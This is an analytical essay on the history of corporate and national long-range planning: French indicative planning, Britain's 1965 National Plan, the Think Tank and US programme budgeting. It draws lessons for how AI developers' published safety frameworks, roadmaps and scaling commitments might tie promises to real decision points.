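# The Rise and Decline of Formal Long-Range Planning, and What It Implies for AI Developers' Safety Roadmaps and Scaling Commitments

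## What long-range planning was, and the promises AI developers now make

Formal long-range planning is a written procedure, repeated on a schedule and run by designated staff, in which an organisation sets goals and allocates resources several years ahead. Governments and large companies took it up between the 1940s and the 1970s. They usually gave the work to a planning unit separate from the managers who ran the factories or programmes. Most of these units later closed, shrank or were absorbed into ordinary management. Since 2023, several companies that build advanced AI systems have published policies on when they will hold back a model, and lists of safety goals with dates. The history of long-range planning offers a way to ask whether such documents change what an organisation does.

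Companies kept doing strategic planning after most of the planning units had closed. *Strategic Planning Research* (Wolf and Floyd, 2013), a review of some thirty years of scholarship, still counts it among the most widely used management tools. The review also cites a 2006 survey in which only 11% of managers said they were satisfied with the results of strategic planning.

### From wartime staff work to the five-year plan

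Before 1945, companies seldom planned on paper or far ahead. In 1916 the French mining executive Henri Fayol recommended making yearly and ten-yearly forecasts and merging them into one programme, but few firms did so. A 1941 study of 31 large American firms, cited in Bahrami's thesis *Design of Corporate Planning Systems* (1981), found that two had five-year plans and about half had annual plans for at least some of their operations.

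The war was probably the largest single influence on the planning that followed, at least in the United States. Armed forces had to match ships, factories and troops many months ahead, and they hired scientists to help. Operations research, the mathematical analysis of questions such as how large a convoy should be, grew out of that work. Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World* recounts how General "Hap" Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, watched scientists and engineers develop radar and the proximity fuze. After the war the air force kept such people at work through Project RAND, a contract with the Douglas aircraft company. According to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, RAND became an independent non-profit in May 1948 and took over the contract that November.

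The methods did not carry over directly to bigger questions. When RAND moved from comparing weapons to studying strategy, Pentagon officers objected that strategy was an art and that the tools of weapons analysis would not work on it. *A Quasi-Analytic Approach to the Business Strategy Problem*, which recounts the dispute, judges the officers only partially right, because strategy could be analysed but needed additional concepts. Business planners later met the same difficulty, since calculation can find the cheapest delivery route but cannot by itself settle whether a company should be in the delivery business at all.

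In peacetime, companies had their own reasons to plan. Bahrami describes the 1950s and 1960s as years of steady growth and cheap borrowing, in which few managers worried about inflation and firms spread into new products and countries. Head-office managers with a dozen unlike divisions could no longer keep track of the business from memory. In *Business Economic Planning* (1976), Eliasson drew on interviews at 62 mostly large American, European and Japanese firms between 1969 and 1974, and he gives size as the basic reason for formal methods. Larger firms had more information and more people, he explains, so they had to standardise how they reached decisions. Capital projects were another reason to plan. Eliasson points out that most of the effects of next year's investment appear only after the annual budget has run out, so a budget alone shows headquarters the cost of a new plant and little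 of the return.

### How many companies planned

In the late 1950s *Long Range Planning*, an article in the journal *Operations Research*, cited four surveys showing that more large firms were adopting formal planning, with most of the increase in the previous five years. Bahrami reports figures from the management scholar George Steiner that by 1963, 60% of the 500 largest American industrial companies had organised formal planning and another 24% intended to. That year *Business Week* cited figures from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California, that 200 of the largest corporations "only play it by ear" (quoted in Puyt, Lie and Madsen, 2024, *From SOFT approach to SWOT analysis, a historical reconstruction*). This is 40% of 500, which matches Steiner's figure, perhaps because both come from the same count. SRI also sold planning advice, so it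 had an incentive to publicise how many firms lacked formal planning.

Other figures are higher. Sheehan, Thain and Spencer (1975), in *The Relationships of Long Range Strategic Planning to Firm Size*, cite a 1962 thesis that put the share at 85% and a 1968 study that put it at 95% for American aerospace firms, and they note that such studies used loose definitions. The 85% figure for 1962 and the 60% figure for 1963 cannot be measures of the same thing. The surveys are good evidence of the direction of the trend, but they don't reliably show how many firms had a planning staff and a written five-year plan.

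Most of the firms Eliasson visited had a planning department, or at least an officer in charge of planning. But he had deliberately picked big, successful companies with sophisticated systems, so his sample overstates how common this was among firms in general.

Weidenbaum and Rockwood (1977), in *Corporate Planning Versus Government Planning*, report that many companies had already scaled down their planning because the departments were expensive and their output often disappointed management. At least one major corporation had dropped the word "planning" from every job title.

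### The consultants and Igor Ansoff

Much of the spread of long-range planning was commercial. SRI's Long Range Planning Service, which sold reports by subscription, had 74 charter subscribers in 1959 and had issued more than 280 reports by mid-1966. Between 1965 and 1970 SRI also ran seminars that taught executives how to plan, at $1,850 for six days. Puyt and colleagues found letters in which a Harvard professor asked for an educational discount. SRI's seminar director refused and suggested he check the list of past attendees for someone who might share the materials.

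One guest lecturer was Igor Ansoff, who had worked at RAND and at the aircraft maker Lockheed. Mintzberg, in *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part I*, credits Ansoff's book *Corporate Strategy* (1965) with boosting strategic planning when it arrived in the mid-1960s. In Ansoff's procedure, managers state the firm's objectives, measure its present position against them, and call the difference the gap. They then search for a strategy and test how much of the gap it closes. If it closes the whole gap, they accept it. If it closes part, they accept it provisionally and look for another. If it does little or makes things worse, they reject it and search again.

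The procedure needs a forecast, and Ansoff's rule was to forecast as far ahead as the firm could be accurate to within about 20%. Mintzberg, who came to think formal strategic planning was a contradiction in terms, replied that no firm can know in advance how far that is.

### The yearly cycle

Planning units went through much the same steps every year. A hypothetical maker of industrial pumps, for example, might have sales of $20 million, a fifth of a $100 million market.

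1. **Forecast.** Staff expect the market to grow 5% a year and reach $127.6 million in year five. If the firm keeps its one-fifth share, it will then sell $25.5 million.
2. **Goals.** Top managers want sales of $32 million in year five. The gap is $6.5 million.
3. **Programmes.** The divisions propose ways to fill it. A line of small pumps should bring in $4 million in year five and will cost $3 million to develop. A sales office abroad should bring in $2.5 million and will cost $1 million.
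4. **Budget.** The first year's share of those costs, $1.5 million for the pumps and $0.4 million for the office, goes into next year's budget. The rest stays on paper.
5. **Review.** A year later the market has grown only 2% and the firm has sold $20.4 million, where the forecast gave $21 million. Staff now expect 4% growth, which means $23.9 million in the same final year. They add a sixth year to the plan and begin again.

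On a forecast of $25.5 million, Ansoff's 20% margin is about $5 million either way, nearly as large as the gap the planning is meant to close.

The review shows whether the plan affects what managers do. The gap has grown to $8.1 million and the programmes fill only $6.5 million of it, which leaves $1.6 million unfilled. Managers can pay for a third programme, cut the goal to $30.4 million, or keep the goal and hope to meet it. Only the first option changes what they spend, but next year's plan will look equally tidy whichever they choose.

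Real systems were more elaborate. In one large American company that Eliasson describes, one man and an assistant combined headquarters' forecasts, the divisions' forecasts and each division's past record into a set of targets. They debated the targets with the people responsible, then broke them down into sales growth, profit margins, productivity and headcount. These figures formed the basis of both the annual budget and the long-term plan. At least 23 of the 30 American firms he studied systematically compared planned with actual figures every month or quarter.

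Yet Eliasson found that major new ventures almost never went through the formal planning system. A few people at the top decided on them separately, in private. Even for ordinary investments, firms normally calculated a project's expected return only after they had decided the investment plan.

### Forecasts, targets and commitments

The pump company's $25.5 million figure is a forecast, a statement of what the firm expects to happen. The $32 million figure is a target, a result the firm says it aims for, with no stated consequence if it misses. Plans easily mix the two because a plan is partly a forecast of something the firm itself controls.

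Eliasson found that, in practice, headquarters often set targets it knew to be too high and excused the failures to meet them. People told him the targets served as both carrot and stick. When pressed for better results, divisions would ask for a lot of investment money now and promise the results in the third or fourth year. Some headquarters planners kept charts of these old promises to bring out at the next round of bargaining.

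A commitment is a public promise to do or not do something, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Suppose the pump company publicly announces that it will not sell the small pumps until an outside laboratory has pressure-tested them. People can check whether it does this. The promise will probably hold only if there is a decision point, a formal step at which someone must consult the plan before the company spends money or releases a product. Otherwise it depends on busy managers remembering it. In most large firms the decision point was the appropriations procedure, the final authorisation to spend on plant and equipment.

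### Frontier safety frameworks and safety roadmaps

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models, such as help with making biological weapons. Anthropic published an early one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The central device is the capability threshold, a described level of ability that is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards. A company might write that it will tighten security and filter requests before it releases any model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. This is an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model reaches the threshold, the company will have the safeguards or it will stop. The promise is also a scaling commitment if it makes training or releasing more capable models depend on safeguards.

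A safety roadmap is a published list of safety goals with target dates, such as the date by which a company means to have a security measure working. It looks much like the goals column of a five-year plan, and each date raises the question of whether it is a target or a commitment. Corporate plans were mostly private and mostly about growth, while safety roadmaps are public and partly about restraint. But in both, people write down what the organisation will do in a later year, and when that year comes, other managers, concerned about money and competitors, decide whether to do it.

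### What to ask of each case

Eliasson met many planners and executives who had only a vague idea of what their planning system was for. Those who could say usually described it as a means of control, used to get information out of the divisions and hold managers to agreed numbers. A planning unit built for control can succeed even if its forecasts are bad, so whether it succeeded depends partly on what its founders wanted.

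A plan's effect depends on which decisions it can influence. One that shapes the stationery budget but not the decision to build a new factory achieves little, however good its procedure. Weidenbaum and Rockwood point out that a company sets goals only for itself, while a government can also influence others through taxes, subsidies, regulation and purchasing. A national plan can therefore affect more decisions, at least in principle.

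It is hard to show that planning changed a decision because, as Sheehan and colleagues point out, nobody can observe how a firm that plans would have done without planning. A company's growth doesn't prove much either. Weidenbaum and Rockwood note that a fast-growing firm can afford planners along with every other kind of staff, and may have made its key product decisions without the planners. The best evidence is records from the time showing that a plan changed a particular decision. Comparison with a similar organisation that did not plan is also useful. Managers' later recollections are weaker evidence, and a plan that happened to come true is weaker still. This test will miss some effects. Bahrami, following the management scholar James Brian Quinn, says the main benefits came from the planning process, which created channels of information and made operating managers look further ahead.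 That may well be right, but these benefits are very difficult to distinguish from what good managers would have done anyway.

When a company closes its planning unit, it matters who made the decision and what survived. A new chief executive may close a unit that worked, and a company may keep one for years to avoid an argument over closing it. Line managers may also take over the forms and the yearly review after the planners leave, in which case the closure is little evidence of whether the planning was useful.

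## National economic plans in France and Britain

France and Britain both tried to plan a whole market economy. In France the state controlled much of the money for industrial investment, and the planners had some say in where it went. The British planners of 1965 had only a growth target and the answers to a questionnaire to work with. The two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it helps separate the effect of a plan from the effect of the money behind it.

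### The First Plan and American money

The French plan began as documentation for American aid requests. During the war, French officials listed the emergency supplies the country would need after liberation. According to Kindleberger's *French Planning* (1967), the French mission in Washington then needed a more systematic statement of the government's intentions. In January 1946 the government therefore merged several offices into the Commissariat général du Plan, or General Planning Commissariat, and put Jean Monnet, its chief negotiator in Washington, in charge. The new office published its first document, a statistical review of the French economy, in English as well as French because it wanted the US Congress to read it.

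Monnet was responsible for negotiating with the Americans how France would use Marshall Plan money for modernisation, according to CVCE's *The Monnet Plan* (1997). The First Plan was to run from 1947 to 1950, but the government extended it to 1952 to match the period of the aid.

Monnet's staff concentrated on six "basic" sectors (coal, electricity, steel, cement, agricultural machinery and transport) and later added fuels and fertilisers. The state had nationalised coal, electricity and the railways, so it could expand those itself. A few large firms dominated most of the other sectors and knew that the state might nationalise them too.

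Under the Marshall Plan, the United States sent goods as aid, French buyers paid for them in francs, and the French government put the francs into "counterpart funds", which it could invest at home. Steel firms could get this and other government money only if they agreed to merge. This was the nearest thing in French planning to a true decision point, because an official could refuse capital to a firm that wanted it.

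The state had other ways to influence investment. It owned the major commercial banks and insurance companies, and the public Caisse des Dépôts collected savings deposits. Private capital markets worked badly, so a firm that wanted to expand needed either its own profits or an allocation from the government. Kindleberger also lists price controls and tax concessions. Sometimes a firm wrote to the ministries of finance and industry with its investment plans, and the ministries wrote back to approve them and list what they would do in return.

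### How the commissions wrote a plan

French planners called their method indicative planning. They published the direction each industry ought to take but gave no orders to individual firms. The Commissariat was small, with about 35 professionals and 140 staff in all. Commissions of officials, employers and other outsiders did most of the work, each covering an industry or a general subject such as manpower. Some 3,000 people served on the commissions and working parties for the Fourth Plan, which covered 1962 to 1965.

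Writing a plan took at least three years. Officials began with several possible growth rates, such as 3, 4.5 and 6% a year, and chose one after consulting a council of interest groups. The government added its main objectives, such as more housing or a better balance of payments. The commissions then worked out what each industry would have to produce in the final year. If the construction commission wanted more steel than the steel commission expected to make, both revised their figures until they roughly agreed.

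Unions were formally full partners, but Kindleberger reports that they declined to take part on a substantial scale because they wanted to keep their freedom of action. Employers and officials therefore had the commissions largely to themselves. Firms that meet every year to discuss how much their industry should produce can easily end up dividing the market, and several writers he cites thought only foreign competition prevented this.

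Kindleberger thought the main effect of these meetings was to convince businessmen that growth was coming, so that they invested for it. He compared the meetings to a revivalist gathering, and another writer objected to his tone.

### French targets and results

The table shows the targets and results of six plans. The entries for the first three come from Kindleberger, who wrote while the Fifth Plan was still in preparation. The growth rates achieved from 1962 onwards are therefore rounded figures from the French national accounts.

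| Plan | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, 1947–52 | Expand six, later eight, basic sectors | Early bottlenecks broken; planners underestimated demand for electricity |
| Second, 1954–57 | Expansion across the whole economy | Most goals exceeded, though not machine tools; rising prices; foreign reserves near zero by 1957 |
| Third, 1958–61 | Output up 20%; trade balance repaired in six years | Growth fell to 1%; interim plan replaced it in 1960; balance repaired in nine months |
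| Fourth, 1962–65 | 5.5% a year | About 6% a year; labour shortages and an anti-inflation programme in 1963 |
| Fifth, 1966–70 | 5% a year | About 5.5% a year |
| Sixth, 1971–75 | About 6% a year | Just under 4% a year |

The planners deserve less credit than this apparently good record up to 1973 suggests. Industry reached some of the Second Plan's four-year targets in two years, growing faster than the planners had foreseen. During the same plan, they tried to limit the expansion of steel.

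Historians disagree about how well the Third Plan went. According to a San José State University lecture page, the growth target was 23% and France met every target except the one for agriculture. In Kindleberger's much less favorable account, the balance-of-payments crisis left the planners with little influence, and at the end of 1958 the government devalued the franc and cut spending. These measures repaired the trade balance in nine months, while the planners had allowed six years. Growth was fast again in 1960 and 1961, so output may well have finished near the original target, but by then the government had already written a different plan.

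The French state also did not always follow its own plan. Early versions of the Fourth Plan had no provision for France's nuclear deterrent, which the government built anyway. The Commissariat preferred a cheaper Alpine tunnel to the one under Mont Blanc, and the government overruled it. Parliament could approve a plan and then not fund its public works.

### Britain's National Plan

By the early 1960s British politicians envied French growth. The Labour politician Castle (1964) recalled in *The Lessons of French Planning* that planning had been "a dirty political word" in Britain until the Conservatives took it up as a way to secure steady growth. Labour won the October 1964 election and created a Department of Economic Affairs under George Brown, the party's deputy leader, to plan for growth while the Treasury kept control of taxes and spending.

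In early 1965 almost every firm of any size filled in a long postal questionnaire from Brown's staff about its expected output, investment and employment up to 1970, according to *The Plan That Failed* (2016), a reprinted essay by a former Treasury economist who opposed the exercise. The government published the National Plan on 16 September 1965, with a target of raising national output by 25% between 1964 and 1970, or 3.8% a year.

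Much of what looked like forecasting in the Plan followed from that target. The trade paper Commercial Motor's *National Plan Forecasts 26 p.1* (1965) told hauliers the next day that their business would grow by at least 26% in five years if the country met the 25% target. A haulier who bought lorries because of this forecast was relying on the government to meet its target, and the government had promised nothing if it failed.

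The weak point of Britain's plan was the pound. At a fixed exchange rate, fast growth drew in imports, and Britain was already borrowing abroad to cover its deficit, as ministers knew. The National Archives' *The National Plan* reproduces a summary from the Prime Minister's files that lists eight actions. The first two are a sharp brake on government spending abroad and a cut in private investment abroad.

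Output fell behind the Plan in the first year. Austen Albu, a minister in Brown's department, told Parliament that this was not a failure because the Plan had allowed for a slower start (Hansard, *National Plan*). That was a fair point, but each slow year made the target harder to reach. If output grew 2% in each of the first two years, it would have to grow 4.7% in each of the remaining four. The company divisions Eliasson described similarly promised headquarters their best results in the third or fourth year.

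On 28 June 1966 Brown was still telling the House of Commons that the Plan was the basis of the government's economic strategy (Hansard, 1966). In another answer before the July spending cuts, he told industrialists to keep aiming at its objectives (Hansard). Three weeks later there was a run on the pound. The Prime Minister, Harold Wilson, chose to defend the exchange rate, and on 20 July he announced spending cuts, higher taxes and a wage freeze. These measures, meant to slow the economy, ended any chance of meeting the Plan's 25% growth target.

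Output rose by about 15% between 1964 and 1970, or 2 to 3% a year, depending on the revision of the national accounts used. Labour spent the next years giving the Plan "a quiet burial", in the words of the World Socialist Movement's *What Plan?*, a hostile account from early 1968. The government devalued the pound in November 1967 and closed Brown's old department in 1969.

It's hard to find a decision that the National Plan changed. Some firms may have built capacity because of it, and if so they were probably worse off than firms that ignored it. Before the government had to choose between keeping to the Plan and defending the pound, the economist Paul Streeten had joked that French planning was indicative and British planning subjunctive. When the choice came, nobody needed to consult the Plan to make it.

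### Was it the credit that did the work?

One reading of these two cases is that the French plan was in effect a lending policy. Firms followed it because they needed state loans, and stopped when they no longer needed them. Britain's plan had no such lending behind it and had no effect.

The steel industry fits this account well. Under the First Plan, Kindleberger reports, public funds and bank credit paid for 61% of the industry's gross investment. Under the Third Plan the figure was 11%. During the first period the government could make steel firms merge. Later, firms in several industries ignored the planners' attempts to slow them down, and they do not seem to have suffered for it. (The 61% includes ordinary bank loans, so it overstates the share that came from the state itself. But the large banks were nationalised, and the fall is steep either way.)

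Credit also gave the planners influence over investment only in circumstances they did not control. A firm will accept conditions on a loan if it badly wants to expand and can't fund the expansion itself. Both were true in the years after the war, because demand was high, investment was very profitable and savings were scarce. Once profits rose, firms could fund their own expansion. When rising wages squeezed profits in 1963, the state's money mattered more again, but firms had less reason to expand.

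The claim goes too far in two places, the first of which is timing. Estrin and Holmes (1983), in *French planning and industrial policy*, judge that planning contributed greatly to French industrial policy and performance until the mid-1960s. If they are right, planning still mattered for several years after steel had largely stopped using public money and bank loans. This is suggestive at best, because steel is only one industry and the state kept its hold on electricity and the railways for much longer, but it leaves room for Kindleberger's view that the meetings themselves made businessmen more confident.

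The second problem for a lender is deciding whom to lend to. French governments between the wars had intervened constantly in the economy without any long-term aims, a practice the French call *dirigisme*. Monnet's staff chose a short list of industries and kept to it for six years. A government with the same money and no list might have spread it over every industry with supporters in parliament. No one can test this, but it seems likely that the list mattered.

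Britain's plan failed because the government put the exchange rate first, not because the plan lacked state credit. The French government faced the same choice under the Second Plan and chose growth, letting its reserves run down almost to zero. This only delayed the currency crisis. In 1958 the government devalued and cut spending, and despite state credit, the Third Plan failed in the same way the British plan would eight years later.

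Neither the plan nor the credit explains much of France's national growth. Sicsic and Wyplosz, in *French Post-war Growth*, attribute the strong growth of the 1950s partly to France catching up with the best foreign methods and replacing its worn-out capital. They place the best years between about 1958 and 1973, after the planners had lost most of their control over investment in steel. West Germany grew fast with no such plan. Kindleberger concluded that planning and growth went together in France but that nobody could establish that one caused the other, and no later work has really settled the question.

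The claim therefore holds for particular investments but not for the economy as a whole. Planners could only persuade when they had no money to withhold. Under the First Plan, they could make an industry's funding conditional, and the steel mergers followed.

### Long-range advice without a plan

After the National Plan, Britain tried something more modest. In 1971 the Conservative Prime Minister Edward Heath set up the Central Policy Review Staff, known as the Think Tank, a small independent unit in the Cabinet Office, the department that serves ministers collectively. The magazine The Critic traces it to a 1970 white paper that promised better policy analysis and clearer priorities. *Inside the Think Tank*, a history by former members Tessa Blackstone and William Plowden that The Critic cites, describes the unit's job as letting ministers think about problems early. The Review Staff produced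 no national plan and set no targets. Unlike the American programme budgeting system of the 1960s, it had no formal role in allocating money to departments.

The unit's influence is hard to trace, since most of its papers went to ministers in private. The best documented case dates from 1971, when its first head, Victor Rothschild, who had run research at the oil company Shell, proposed that government departments should commission applied research as customers, with scientists as their contractors. The government adopted most of this in a white paper the following year and moved part of the research councils' money to departments. The French plan's influence is seldom documented this clearly, with a written proposal, a decision soon afterwards and a change in who held the budget.

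Other advice had no such effect. In December 1975 the unit published a report arguing that Britain had too many car factories and too much capacity, but that same month the government paid to rescue Chrysler's British operation. In 1982 Robin Ibbs, the unit's departing head, warned that ministers could never safely assume they would win a confrontation with the miners. Two years later the miners began a year-long strike, and the government, with large coal stocks ready, won. Ibbs's warning may have been one reason the government prepared so carefully, but it is equally possible that he was wrong.

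Under Margaret Thatcher, the Review Staff's most radical paper set out options for cutting the state, including replacing free health care with compulsory private insurance and charging for education. This long-range advice reached the Cabinet and made a number of ministers furious. The Sunday Post, reporting on the released files, describes a cabinet revolt, after which Thatcher quietly kept pursuing the ideas.

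Thatcher abolished the unit in June 1983, just after winning an election. Her official explanation, in Hansard (1983), was that others now did its work, since departments had their own planning units, the Cabinet Office secretariat had grown, and Downing Street had a policy unit and special advisers. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Government machinery* (2013) lists a file for 1981 to 1983 whose title refers to her dissatisfaction with the Review Staff. The file opens with a minute from December 1981 in which the unit's head offers, at her request, work on the government's strategy for the next five years. So she had wanted long-range advice from the unit, at least at first.

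Some of the Review Staff's members joined the Downing Street policy unit, according to *Filling the hole in the centre* (2024), a history of that unit. The Review Staff had advised the whole Cabinet, while the policy unit worked for the Prime Minister. Some of the people and analysis therefore survived, but other ministers lost a source of advice that belonged to no department.

### How the French plan became an advisory office

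France reached a similar arrangement more slowly. French planners assumed that people in France would mostly buy French goods, which became less true every year with the Common Market. A commission in Paris could agree on how many refrigerators the French would buy, but it could not decide who would make them. In 1962 General Motors closed a refrigerator plant at Gennevilliers and dismissed 685 workers because Italian refrigerators were cheaper. A month later Remington Rand dismissed 800 near Lyon and moved production of its portable typewriters to the Netherlands.

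Finance also became less dependent on the state. Firms paid for more of their investment out of profits, private lending revived, and in the 1980s governments began selling off the nationalised banks and companies. *Growth Declines Are Often Abrupt* (Pisani-Ferry, 2015) describes a government that in the 1960s was proud of planning for high and stable growth, until the first oil shock. After 1973 the planning commissions had to discuss how to share out a shortfall, a much less welcome subject than growth.

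The decline of French planning had started before the oil shock. In its 1969–70 session the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, published a report on the coming Sixth Plan with a section headed, in translation, "is there still a Plan?" Estrin and Holmes attribute the decline after the mid-1960s to the difficulty of regulating every industry in a complex economy and to the planners' loss of their place in the French elite. The decline was also partly a choice by governments. Beaune (2026), who heads the present planning office, writes in *La loi des grandes options* that from the late 1970s governments came to see planning as useless, outdated or even presumptuous. He concedes that French planning had shown its limits by then.

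France's last plan ended in 1992. The Commissariat continued to write reports until 2006, when the government replaced it with a Centre for Strategic Analysis, which became France Stratégie in 2013. In 2020, during the Covid pandemic, President Macron revived the title of high commissioner for planning and gave it to François Bayrou, so France had two such bodies for five years. In May 2025 Bayrou, by then Prime Minister, signed the decree that merged them into the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan (2025).

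The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2025-450 du 23 mai 2025* (2025) gives the new body six tasks, including studying the future, evaluating policies and coordinating planning between ministries. The body must publish its reports and send an annual one to Parliament, but the decree does not require any minister to consult them before spending money. It is therefore more like Heath's Think Tank than Monnet's Commissariat, except that its reports are public.

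An amendment in the Assemblée nationale to remove the 2020 body's funding argued that it had produced only 18 notes in four years and had no real influence on public decisions. In June 2026 sixteen deputies proposed closing the merged office on 1 January 2027. Tryzna, Juvin and colleagues (2026) argue in their bill, *Proposition de loi portant sur la suppression du Haut-commissariat*, that the office duplicates work done elsewhere and lets ministries neglect their own long-term thinking. Thatcher had used the duplication argument in 1983.

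A few days later, Beaune answered that France has too many plans. It has a low-carbon strategy, an energy programme, military spending laws and research strategies, and nobody ranks them against one another. He says the spending laws do not bind Parliament, promise more than the budget can pay for, and lapse almost at once. He proposes that each new parliament vote a five-year law setting out what the country will do and what it will give up. A binding financial law would follow from it and override the annual budgets, which would require amending the constitution.

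He acknowledges that governments might pass such a law and then forget it, and in response he proposes public indicators and a yearly review in Parliament. The review would embarrass a government that broke its word. The binding financial law matters more, because it would bring the plan back to the attention of the people who spend the money, but it is also much harder to pass.

The office still gives advice. In November 2026 it published a note recommending that pensions adjust automatically. Boursorama's *Dépenses sociales* (2026) reported this recommendation and the office's proposals on unemployment insurance.

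## Programme budgeting in the Pentagon and the US civilian agencies

In the 1960s the US government tried to plan its own spending several years ahead, though it never adopted a national plan like the French one. Robert McNamara introduced the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) at the Pentagon in 1961. President Johnson told the civilian agencies to copy it in 1965, and the Nixon administration dropped it for them in 1971. The Pentagon still runs a version. Government spending already has a strong decision point, because an agency can't spend money until Congress approves it. The question for PPBS is therefore whether the plan reached the people who wrote the budget and voted on it.

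### From programme structure to budget

A traditional federal budget listed what an agency would buy, such as salaries, rent and supplies. PPBS started from what the agency was trying to achieve. Staff first wrote a programme structure, which sorted all the agency's work by purpose. *Performance Budgeting* (1997), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, illustrates this with education. Secondary education is a category, college preparation and vocational courses are subcategories, and teachers, books and buildings are the elements at the bottom.

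Staff then wrote a five-year plan, updated every year, showing what each programme would cost and produce. Where there was a real choice to make, they wrote an issue paper comparing the alternatives. Havens (1977), in *Looking Back at PPBS*, explains that officials were meant to make the real decisions at this stage, using the issue papers. The first year of the plan would then become the President's budget request.

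Suppose a labour department wants to get unemployed people into work. Its issue paper compares classroom courses, which cost $2,000 a trainee and get half of them jobs, with subsidised training inside firms, which costs $3,000 a trainee and gets 80% of them jobs. The courses cost $4,000 per job and the training in firms costs $3,750, so the secretary chooses the firms. A good issue paper would also mention that if only 70% of the trainees in firms found jobs, the cost per job would be about $4,290 and the courses would be cheaper. The five-year plan then has the department training 10,000 people in the first year, at a cost of $30 million, and 20,000 in the fifth.

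Congress, however, doesn't vote money for training programmes as such. It votes money for accounts, and each account pays for parts of several programmes. Staff therefore need a table to convert one into the other, which budget officials called a crosswalk. For the imaginary department's first year, in millions of dollars, it might look like this:

| Programme | Salaries account | Grants account | Buildings account | Total |
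| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job training | 6 | 21 | 3 | 30 |
| Job placement offices | 25 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| Factory inspection | 19 | 9 | 2 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |

The secretary decides by programme (row), but Congress votes by account (column). If a committee cuts the salaries account by $5 million, it cuts all three programmes without having considered any of them. The secretary must then decide which programme loses staff, and the five-year plan is out of date in its first year.

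### McNamara's Pentagon

Before 1961 the army, navy and air force drew up their budgets largely on their own, one year at a time. GAO describes the result as duplicative and inequitable. The air force planned its missiles separately from the navy's missile submarines, though both were meant for retaliating against a Soviet nuclear attack.

McNamara left the presidency of Ford to run the Pentagon and hired Charles Hitch, a RAND economist, as his comptroller. RAND had worked on programme budgets during the 1950s. Hitch's staff grouped the forces into "program packages" by mission, so that bombers, land-based missiles and submarines appeared together, with costs for several years ahead. The department reviewed its requirements, turned them into a five-year programme for the whole defence establishment, and drew each annual budget from it. A new systems analysis office under Alain Enthoven, another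 RAND economist, compared different ways of carrying out the same mission.

In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith credited this kind of analysis with holding down the number of nuclear missiles. They presented estimates that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would destroy about 76% of its industry and kill about 30% of its people, while 800 would destroy 77% of the industry and kill 39% of the people. On these figures, doubling the force would add very little deterrence. Some air force generals wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles, but McNamara stopped at 1,000.

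Others doubt that the analysis produced the Minuteman figure. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the strategist Desmond Ball traced it to bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon, the air force and Congress. The journalist David Halberstam, in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), tells a story in which President Kennedy's advisers argue that 450 missiles would be enough. McNamara agrees, but explains that he is asking for 950 because Congress would not accept fewer.

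The story is second-hand, but it fits the arithmetic better than Enthoven and Smith's account does. The United States was also building 41 submarines with 656 missiles, and it kept its bombers. A calculation in which extra warheads add little beyond 400 can explain why McNamara refused 3,000 missiles, but not why he settled on 1,000. He probably used the analysis to argue for a ceiling and set its height for political reasons. It also isn't clear that he needed PPBS for this, because a few capable analysts could have produced a good study of missile numbers for him without a programme structure.

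### Why Johnson extended it

On 25 August 1965 Johnson announced that the whole executive branch would adopt the system. He promised that with it the government would find better and cheaper ways of working, learn which programmes deserved more money and which less, and make decisions "as up-to-date, I think, as our space-exploring program". It was a confident time. The economy had grown by more than 5% a year since 1961, inflation was just over 1%, and the Pentagon's system was highly regarded. Johnson was also starting many new social programmes and wanted to control them "rather than having them control us". Havens, who worked in the Budget Bureau and its successor for ten years, remembered a president who wanted almost endless information and had no intention of letting technicians make his decisions.

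The Budget Bureau, the President's budget office, issued instructions on 12 October that required 22 departments and agencies to adopt the system and encouraged 17 smaller ones to do so. Each had ten days to name a responsible official and another twenty to make tentative decisions on its broad programme categories. Final programme structures were due by 1 February 1966, so the civilian agencies had less than six months. GAO contrasts this with more than ten years of development and several hundred analysts at the Pentagon. The ten years must include RAND's work in the 1950s, since McNamara had been in office for only four and a half years when Johnson made his announcement.

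The Bureau also told agencies that the new system would not change the form of their budget requests, either to the Bureau or to Congress. This was presumably meant to reassure them, and as a result every agency now prepared two sets of figures, programme figures for the new documents and account figures for the budget. The Bureau started asking for crosswalks between the two only in July 1967. A year later it admitted in its own commentary that the two-track system was confusing and burdensome.

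In November 1966 Johnson complained to his cabinet that too many agencies had been slow, and that top managers were not using PPBS to make decisions. He told agency heads to take part personally and told the Budget Director to report on their progress. Yet the agencies did put resources into it. In the first two years they created almost 900 PPBS jobs and filled nearly 400 of them with new hires, and within four years more than 4,500 staff had attended training courses.

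### What the 1969 surveys found

GAO and the Budget Bureau each surveyed the agencies to assess the results of programme budgeting. Keith Marvin of GAO and Andrew Rouse of the Bureau published the findings together in 1969, in a collection of papers for the Joint Economic Committee of Congress. The surveys covered sixteen agencies and drew on more than 400 interviews.

Marvin and Rouse sorted the agencies into five groups because progress varied so much. In most of the agencies, planning, programming and budgeting went on much as they had before 1965. Wherever the system had made real progress, they found that the head of the agency wanted analysis and used it in making decisions, and that the agency had enough capable analysts to supply it. They also looked for the progress reports that were supposed to go to the President, but apparently nobody had submitted or asked for any.

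This is good evidence by the standards of planning history, because the interviewers talked to people while the system was running, and the Budget Bureau, which was responsible for it, had every reason to report success. The finding about agency heads is harder to interpret. An agency head who likes analysis may make PPBS work, but would probably have commissioned studies anyway, in which case the system gets credit for the agency head's work. Marvin and Rouse could not separate the effect of the system from that of the agency head because every agency had received the same instructions at the same time.

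Other evidence from the time points to more practical problems. Many of the programme memoranda, the papers in which agencies were supposed to justify their choices, contained no analysis of major alternatives, so the Bureau sharply reduced what it asked for. GAO reported in July 1969 that the federal government often could not find out what its grant-funded programmes had produced. Congressional hearings found that officials needed common rules for valuing future benefits, and recommended standard interest rates. A benefit of $1,000 that arrives in ten years is worth $744 today at 3% and $386 at 10%, so an agency can make the same dam look worthwhile or wasteful by choosing its rate.

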